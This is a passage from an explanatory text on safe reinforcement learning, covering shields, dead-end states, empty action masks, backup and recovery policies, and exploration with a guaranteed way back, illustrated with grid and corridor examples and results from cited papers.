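*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) also keeps harm separate from reward, but discounts it. Suppose harm has a cost of 1 and always follows a dead end within $H$ steps. The lowest possible discounted cost is then at least $\gamma^{H-1}$ in a dead end and 0 in a safe state, so a threshold between these values separates the two kinds of state.

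With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 16$, the gap is about 0.21. With $H = 80$, it is only about 0.0002, which error in a learned estimate could easily hide. The cost must also be the cost under the best recovery policy. An earlier method uses the cost under the agent's current task policy, so it can misclassify a safe state as a dead end just because the agent still acts badly there.

More recent work applies the idea to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that two actions can have the same immediate reward, cost and likelihood even though only one leads to a dead end. Any rule based only on those three quantities scores the two actions equally. The paper's ideal rule adds the log probability of a safe and successful continuation, so an action that leads to a dead end scores $\log 0 = -\infty$, and all the actions tie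 if every one of them leads to a dead end.

### Which action gets the credit

A shield changes what the agent learns as well as what it does. Suppose the agent proposes moving north into lava, and a post-shield moves it east instead, to a goal with a reward of 1. The learning program can record this step in several ways.

| What the program records | Estimate for north | Estimate for east |
|---|---|---|
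| Reward for the proposed action | rises | unchanged |
| Reward for the executed action | unchanged | rises |
| Reward for the executed action, penalty for the proposal | falls | rises |

Crediting the proposed action is harmless while the shield is on, because proposing north does produce a reward. Without the shield, an agent that follows the same estimate moves into the lava. Crediting the executed action keeps the estimates accurate for the environment, but the agent learns nothing about north and may keep proposing it.

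Penalizing the proposal teaches the agent to avoid north, but the designer chooses the size of the penalty, which doesn't measure the actual harm. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a shield doesn't need to alter the reward, since it corrects unsafe actions during both training and use. In their larger grid experiment, the version with this penalty settled on a worse route.

Policy-gradient methods need more care because they directly raise the probability of actions that were followed by high returns. Their usual formula assumes that the agent's own policy chose each action, so treating the shield's choices as the agent's can push the policy in the wrong direction.

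*SafeExplorer* (2026) develops a corrected update for robots with a recovery policy that takes over when they leave a safe region. In tests, three simulated robots left the region 2.1 to 4.2 times less often with the full method than with a variant that lacked its "hard outcome gate".

Ant, a four-legged robot whose recovery policy was unreliable, survived 91.3% of its exits with the gate and 70.4% without it. The paper suggests that the gate steers the main policy towards places where recovery works. On the other two robots, recovery was already reliable and the gate made almost no difference to survival. The figures come from one training run per setting, so they don't show how much the results vary between runs.

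### A mask with no allowed action

Designers often build a pre-shield as an action mask, which contains a 1 for each allowed action and a 0 for each blocked one. A neural network gives each action a score $z_a$, and the program turns the scores and the mask $m_a$ into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{m_a e^{z_a}}{\sum_b m_b e^{z_b}}.$$

When at least one action is allowed, the probabilities sum to 1. In a trapped state with no fallback, every $m_a$ is 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. Most numerical software returns "not a number". If the program uses that result to update the network, the error can spread through the network's parameters and ruin the training run.

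To avoid dividing by zero, many programs replace the score of each blocked action with a very large negative number. If the shield blocks every action, all the scores become the same, so the agent chooses among the blocked actions with equal probability, and the program reports no error.

Programs that pick the action with the highest estimate also have trouble in trapped states. If every blocked action has an estimate of $-\infty$, all the actions tie, and a program that breaks ties by order always picks the first one on its list. The infinite value can also enter the Q-learning update for the previous state.

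A shield defined by actions instead of states doesn't avoid this problem. Politowicz and colleagues argue that such a shield prevents further unsafe actions even after the agent has entered an unsafe state, but that can be true only if the agent still has a safe action.

A program should therefore check for an empty mask before it calculates any probabilities. It can then use a fallback rule or, in a simulator, end the episode and apply the penalty immediately. In the corridor, the agent would then receive the penalty on the same turn as the object, so any penalty above 0.5 would outweigh the object's reward, whatever the discount factor. But if the episode ended there, the agent would never practise acting inside a trap.

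### Little practice near the trap

A good shield causes the same lack of practice. In the corridor, the shield that keeps the agent in the winning region prevents it from reaching 36 of the 64 combinations of depth and distance. In the other 28, the shield blocks the 20 moves that lead into a trap. If the program updates estimates only for executed actions, the estimates for these moves keep their starting value, usually zero.

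Suppose each step gives a reward of $-0.1$ and the agent is at $d = 3$, $k = 4$, where only the move towards the exit is safe. The agent needs four steps to reach the shelter, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ it learns a value of about $-0.34$ for that move. Its estimates for standing still and going deeper remain at zero. If the designer removes the shield, the agent takes one of these two moves because their estimates are higher, and it is trapped immediately.

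The agent may have trained for thousands of episodes without a capture, but it did so with the shield, so that record doesn't show how the agent would do alone. Starting all the estimates at a very low value would keep the agent from overrating actions it has never tried, at least if it stores the estimates in a table. A neural network estimates the value of untried actions from similar ones it has tried, so it may be wrong near the edge of a trap, where one step makes a large difference.

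The lack of practice matters even if the shield stays on, because a faulty model can still allow the agent to enter a trap. A fallback that picks the action with the highest Q-value then relies on estimates that are not based on experience.

One remedy is to have the agent also learn which emergency action to choose, as in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026). On a small grid with random deviations, where the shortest safe path took eight steps, the agent's final policy often reached the goal and had zero probability of entering an unsafe state. Two earlier methods reached the goal less often and were likely to enter unsafe states. But the emergency action apparently guaranteed safety in this grid, so the test doesn't show what the agent would learn in a state where every action is unsafe.

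A designer can give the agent experience of trapped states by starting some episodes there in simulation, where a capture does no damage. The simulated pursuer has to behave realistically because its behavior affects what the agent can learn. If the pursuer never pauses, the agent can learn only to postpone the capture, but if it sometimes pauses, the agent can learn to wait near the exit and leave during a pause.

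## How designers keep agents out of trapped states

Practice in trapped states prepares an agent for them, but its designer would rather prevent them. Prevention is easiest before training, while the designer can still change the map, the list of actions and the safety rules.

### Checking the start and the rules

The backward algorithm gives the designer a list of safe starting states. In the corridor, 28 of the 64 combinations of depth and distance are safe, so a program that randomises starting positions should draw only from those. A real robot needs the same check whenever someone switches it on. If its battery dies in cell 5 and the pursuer comes closer before someone replaces the battery, the robot may restart in a trap.

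A safe start doesn't help for long if the shield can run out of permitted actions later. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call a shield "non-blocking" if it meets two conditions:

- it permits at least one choice in the starting state;
- every choice it permits leads, with certainty, to another state where it permits at least one choice.

The shield that keeps the agent in the winning region is non-blocking, which means it always allows at least one action. A shield with a fixed risk limit often lacks this property. In the earlier example, the fixed-limit shield allowed a move in which a gust could push the agent onto slippery tile 1, and then blocked every action there. The designer can fix this by marking tile 1 as unsafe and running the backward algorithm again, so that the shield forbids that move.

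This repair can remove many cells. If every move from some firm cell carries a small chance of such a gust, the algorithm removes that cell too, then perhaps its neighbours. The risk budget described earlier is less drastic, because it only requires the agent to keep enough budget for the way back from tile 1.

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require a "proper" shield to have a safe action for every possible combination of an observation and a history of steps that broke no rule. A program checks this before anyone deploys the robot. If the check fails, the designer has to change the system.

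They tested the idea on a simulated robot that drives to a target among obstacles, which it detects with distance sensors. One rule forbids any move that would hit an obstacle in the next step. Another forbids repeating a recent action in the same place, so that the robot doesn't go back and forth forever. For this second rule, the program sorts positions and actions into groups and treats all members of a group as the same.

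Together, the two rules can create a trap, though both sound reasonable. Suppose an agent enters a grid cell with a single exit, leaves and comes back soon afterwards. It isn't allowed to use the exit again yet, and every other direction leads into a wall. It can stand still once, but then the rule forbids that too.

The table shows how many of the 500 test episodes in Kim and colleagues' study had this kind of conflict, in which the shield found no permitted action.

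| Past steps the rule remembers | 3 action groups | 5 action groups | 30 action groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

With 30 action groups and a memory of 100 steps, the shield never failed in the tests, but the formal check showed that it could fail. Testing alone would probably have missed this. A shield that fails in 0.6% of episodes still has about a 5% chance of getting through 500 episodes without a failure.

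A robot can still crash after the check passes, because its sensors can miss obstacles. Kim and colleagues also tested a deliberately bad driver, a trained policy without its distance readings. It crashed in 78% of runs on its own, in none with the collision rule, and in about 1% with both rules. They attribute the crashes with both rules to gaps in what the sensors could observe. The check covers every possible reading, but an obstacle between two sensor beams doesn't appear in the reading.

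### Changing the map, the actions or the rules

A check may fail because of a flaw in the model. Brorholt and colleagues used a coarse grid to model a point moving in a circle, and the grid had no safe cells left, although the point never hit anything. A designer should therefore try a better model before rebuilding a warehouse.

If the trap is real, adding a shelter may remove it. Suppose the designer replaces the corridor's back wall with a second shelter, S2, which the pursuer also can't enter.

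```
...[ ][ ][ ][ ][J][1][2][3][4][5][6][7][8][S2]
               [S]
```

All 36 trapped combinations disappear. The agent is always further along the corridor than the pursuer, and both move one cell per turn, so an agent that runs for S2 gets there first. It escapes even if the pursuer is already in the cell behind it, because the agent moves first.

A shelter off the side of the corridor can also work, depending on its position. If it opens off cell $m$, an agent at depth $d > m$ needs $d - m$ moves to reach the opening, and the pursuer needs $k + m$. The agent is therefore trapped only if $d > m$ and $k \le d - 2m$.

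| Side shelter | Trapped combinations out of 64 |
|---|---|
| none | 36 |
| off cell 1 | 21 |
| off cell 2 | 10 |
| off cell 3 | 3 |
| off cell 4 | 0 |

The shelter off cell 4 has a weakness that S2 doesn't. If the agent is in cell 8 and the pursuer has already reached the junction, both need four moves to reach cell 4, so the agent is trapped. In either shelter, the agent is safe but may be kept from its work for as long as the pursuer waits outside.

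Giving the agent better actions also helps. If it could move two cells per turn, it would be trapped only when $k$ is at most half of $d$, which leaves 16 trapped combinations. But a faster robot costs more money, and the extra speed might create new traps on a slippery grid.

Designers often reach for a "stop" action, which helps only where standing still is safe. In the notation of the backward algorithm, stopping rescues a state $s$ if

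$$\mathrm{Post}(s,\text{stop}) \subseteq W.$$

On a grid with stationary lava and reliable moves, stopping keeps the agent in state $s$, so it can wait there forever and $s$ is in the winning region. With a pursuer, stopping keeps the agent in the same cell, but the state changes. For example, stopping at $d = 4$, $k = 4$ can lead to $d = 4$, $k = 3$, which is another trapped state. On a slippery tile, an agent that tries to stop can still slide into the lava.

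The last option is to change the rules. For the cell with a single exit, the designer could shorten the memory or exempt the exit from the no-repeat rule. The agent may then go back and forth for longer, which wastes time but does no harm. But if the designer removes a rule that prevents real harm, the check passes without making anyone safer.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

These checks need a map, which an agent exploring an unknown grid doesn't have. Such an agent can instead avoid entering a cell until it has identified a way back.

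Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most exploration methods assume any state can be reached from any other. This assumption fails for a robot that can fall into a crater and get stuck. Where it holds, no mistake is permanent, so an agent can simply head for the states it has seen least.

Their grid world shows this with heights from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any distance but can climb only one level at a time. Here is a small version, in which the agent moves in four directions and sees the heights of the cells next to it:

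```
[A:3][B:1]
[D:3][C:?]
```

The agent is on A. If it drops to B, it can't climb straight back, because A is two levels higher. The only other way back is through C and D, which works only if C has height 2. If the five possible heights for C are equally likely, dropping to B gives the agent an 80% chance of getting stuck. But it can walk to D first and look at C from there. If C has height 2, dropping to B is safe.

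Moldovan and Abbeel turn this caution into a condition on the agent's whole plan. Someone may recall the agent at a random time $T$, and the plan is acceptable if

$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_o}\big[\Pr\nolimits_{\pi_r}(\text{reach } s_0 \text{ from } S_T)\big] \ge \delta.$$

Here $\beta$ is the agent's belief about which environment $P$ it is in, $\pi_o$ is the exploration policy, $S_T$ is the state at the time of the recall, $\pi_r$ is a policy for returning to the home state $s_0$, and $\delta$ is the required chance of getting back, such as 0.98.

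The same return policy has to work in every environment the agent considers possible. Suppose a pit has two ramps, one solid and one that collapses under the agent, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A way out exists in either case, but the agent has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

Replacing the uncertain environment with an average one is also a mistake, because it can overstate the agent's chance of escape. Suppose a ledge is equally likely to be climbable or not. In the average model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, so ten attempts almost always get the agent out. In reality, if the first attempt fails, the other nine will too, so the agent's chance of getting out is still 50%.

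Deciding whether an acceptable plan exists is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use the average model but deduct something for uncertainty. For a climb that works with probability $p$, the deduction is $2p(1-p)$ per attempt. If $v$ is the estimated chance of getting back by this climb, then

$$v = p + (1-p)v - 2p(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = 2p - 1.$$

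The true chance of success is $p$. For $p = 0.8$, the program estimates 0.6, so it puts the chance of failure at 0.4 instead of 0.2. For the ledge with $p = 0.5$, it estimates zero. This error biases the program toward staying home, and it disappears once the agent has seen whether it can climb the ledge.

The algorithm first finds the return policy with the highest estimate from each state. It then looks for the exploration policy expected to yield the most new information while meeting the return condition. After every step, it updates its belief and plans again, with the agent's current position as the new home. The limit therefore applies to each new plan separately, so for any $\delta$ below 1 the permitted risks can add up over a long trip.

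In randomly generated grids from 10 by 10 to 40 by 40 cells, the cautious agent explored more of the map than agents without the condition, because an agent stuck in a pit stops exploring.

Moldovan and Abbeel also simulated a rover on a real piece of Martian terrain, two kilometres by one, divided into a grid of 50 by 100 squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, fell in 15,000 steps, and the planning time per step.

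| Required chance of return | Fall in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| no requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

Without the requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. A plan based on the average model did just as badly, even with a required chance of 0.98. Among the cautious settings, the rover learned more when it accepted more risk. With a required chance of 1, it could not explore safely because it could never be completely certain of a slope.

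*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) treats a related problem, in which the agent infers whether a state is safe from what it knows about others. (A Gaussian process is a statistical model that can predict a value at an unvisited place from measurements elsewhere.) The paper points out that an agent could enter a state that is safe and within reach, and still get stuck there with no safe action. It therefore also looks for a way back, using the operator

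$$R^{\mathrm{ret}}(S,\overline{S}) = \overline{S} \cup \{\, s \in S : \text{some action leads from } s \text{ into } \overline{S} \,\},$$

where $\overline{S}$ is the set the agent must be able to return to and $S$ contains the states it may pass through. Applying the operator repeatedly finds longer routes. In the small height grid with C at height 2, let $\overline{S}$ contain A and D. The first application adds C, from which the agent can climb to D, and the second adds B, from which it can climb to C.

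The operator assumes that each action has one fixed outcome. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) allows for random outcomes. It requires that the agent have some probability of getting back from every state along the return route, and that it never leave the set of states and actions already certified as safe. If a climb on safe ground works only half the time, the agent can keep trying because a failed attempt does no harm.

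This kind of caution permanently rules out some goals. If the only way to a goal is down a cliff, the agent never gets there, even if the valley below is safe. To complete such a task, the agent also needs a safe place to return to in the valley.

A known way back can also close behind the agent. In the corridor, the pursuer can cut off the agent's route to the exit. A map of the cells doesn't show this danger, because every cell has a route to the exit. The state has to include the pursuer's position, and the agent has to check that the way back will stay open whatever the pursuer does in the meantime.

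### Keeping a backup policy ready

An agent can make that check at every step if it has a backup policy. Let $B$ be the set of states from which the backup policy is sure to keep the agent safe. The shield executes the learner's action $a$ if

$$\mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq B,$$

and otherwise hands over to the backup policy. If the agent starts in $B$, it always has a way to stay there, because either the learner's action passes the test or the backup policy acts. Designers don't need to compute the whole winning region, which may be far too large.

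Model predictive shielding performs this test by simulation. Before each step, a program simulates the learner's action followed by the backup policy. It accepts the action if the simulation ends somewhere the agent can stay safe indefinitely, such as the shelter. Stopping the simulation after a fixed number of collision-free steps would bring back the problem of short lookahead.

The better the backup policy, the more the agent may do. In the original corridor, a backup policy could have the agent walk straight to the shelter, pause for a turn after each step, or stand still. The policy with pauses is sure to work only if $k > 2d$, because the pursuer gains a cell during every pause.

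| Backup policy | Combinations out of 64 that it can handle | Deepest cell the shield allows if the pursuer waits eight steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight out | 28 | 6 |
| Pause after each step | 12 | 3 |
| Stand still | 0 | none, the agent never leaves the shelter |

With pausing as the backup policy, the agent can't fetch an object from cell 5, even though it could do so safely. The shield blocks the way because pausing couldn't get the agent out again, so the shield is safe but stricter than it needs to be.

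The reverse error is dangerous. Suppose the designer believes that the backup policy walks straight out, but the robot's motor forces a pause after each step. The shield accepts $d = 4$, $k = 6$. If the backup policy takes over there, after four turns the agent is trapped in cell 2, with the pursuer two steps from the junction. The same error affects 16 of the 28 combinations that the shield accepts.

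A designer should test the backup policy on the real machine, starting at the edge of the region it is meant to cover, where a small delay matters most.

### Training the backup policy

*RECREG* (2026) trains a backup policy alongside the task policy. The backup policy learns only to minimise the probability of harm, with no discount for later harm. At each step, a shield estimates the risk of the task policy's action, assuming the backup policy acts from then on. If that risk is too high, the backup policy acts instead.

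The backup policy has to meet the starting condition described earlier, but it needn't be optimal. A better backup policy lets the shield permit more actions. On the slippery strip, stepping from W onto tile 1 has a risk of 0.1 if the backup policy always goes to the nearest firm ground, and 0.271 if it always crosses to E. Under a limit of 0.15, the shield permits the step only with the first policy.

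An earlier method, Recovery RL, also trains separate task and recovery policies. According to *RECREG*, its risk estimate assumes that the task policy continues to act, with the recovery policy stepping in when needed. A reckless task policy can then make an action look riskier than it would be if the recovery policy took over, and the shield intervenes more than necessary. (This is a competitor's description of Recovery RL, so it may not be the most generous one.)

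How much *RECREG* guarantees depends on what the designer knows. If the transition probabilities are known, the guarantee holds from the first episode. If the program has to estimate them, it holds only after the agent has tried each action in each state on the order of

$$\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon'}\right)^2 |S| \,\log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta}$$

times. Here $H$ is the number of steps within which danger shows up, $\varepsilon'$ is the permitted error in the risk, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the estimates are off. For 100 states, four actions, $H = 10$, $\varepsilon' = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 900 million tries per action in each state, ignoring a constant factor. A version that learns the risk directly, without a model, has a guarantee only once learning has converged.

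The experimental results look much better than you would expect from this number. The versions of *RECREG* met the required safety level by the end of training in most of the small test environments, and the exceptions were mainly in the larger ones. The table compares the version that knows the probabilities with the risk-budget shield by Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, which also needs to know them.

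| Grid | Required safety | *RECREG*: reward | *RECREG*: safe episodes | Budget: reward | Budget: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 1.00 | 100% | 0.93 | 97.8% |
| Coloured bombs | 99% | 26.3 | 99.7% | 19.0 | 98.5% |
| Small PAC-MAN | 99% | 0.995 | 99.7% | 0.966 | 99.3% |

The shortfall on the bomb grid is within the margin of error. In theory, an agent using the budget shield can earn as much reward as the overall limit allows. But the agent has to divide its budget among all possible next states as well as choose a move, which makes learning harder. In practice, a cruder shield with a good backup policy did better.

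*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) learns an emergency action instead of a whole rescue route. At each step, a regular controller chooses a direction and an emergency controller chooses a safety mode. The emergency controller maximises

$$\lambda = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} \log \Pr(\text{no harm in the first } n \text{ steps}),$$

assuming that the regular controller makes the worst choices. If the agent survives each step with probability 0.99, $\lambda$ is about $-0.01$. The best possible value is zero.

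In the paper's five-by-five grid, three hazardous cells lie between the start and the goal. The agent moves in its chosen direction 70% of the time in the normal mode and 60% of the time in the protective mode, but in the protective mode it stays where it is whenever it would otherwise enter a hazard. The protective mode is therefore safe by construction, and the emergency controller only has to learn that, which it did within 150,000 training steps.

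The guarantee holds only if every safe state has an emergency action of this kind that works whatever the regular controller does. It covers the policy after learning has converged, but not the exploration beforehand. The theory also assumes that every action has some chance of keeping the agent safe for one more step. This assumption fails in the corridor when the agent is in cell 8 and the pursuer is in cell 7 if the pursuer always attacks, because no action can then keep the agent safe. The method can learn which emergency action to use, but the designer has to make one available.

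### Staying safe without getting stuck

A backup policy can keep an agent safe and still ruin its performance. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows this on grids of six by six or seven by seven cells. The agent first learns a route with Dyna-Q, a form of Q-learning that also trains the agent on a model of the environment. New obstacles then block the route.

Without a shield, the agent hit an obstacle. With a shield that replaced every unsafe move with "stop", it reached the obstacle and stayed there, because its learned policy kept selecting the same blocked move. Stopping was safe here, but it kept the agent from reaching its goal.

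The paper's shield instead simulates the next few steps with the safety rules in force and updates the agent's estimates for nearby states. It then picks the best safe action according to the new estimates. With the shortest prediction, the agent was still circling after 30 steps. With a prediction one step longer, it found the new shortest route. An occasional random choice among the safe actions also helps the agent escape such loops.

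With the extra planning, each step on this grid took about 1.2 seconds, compared with 0.7 for an agent retrained with the obstacles in place. Looking another step ahead raised the time to 1.8 seconds.

Stopping is sometimes the better choice. On a second grid, a gate on the learned route stayed closed until the third step. The agent with the simple shield waited at the gate and then took the shortest path, while the agent with the predictive shield was about 6% slower on average. But if the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, a detour would have been quicker than waiting.

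The safety proof assumes that the designer supplies a working backup controller and that the agent starts where this controller can keep it safe. Moving obstacles make such a controller much harder to find. An obstacle that moves at most one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of even the larger grid. A backup controller that has to avoid all 25 may have no safe move, even if the obstacle never comes near the agent.
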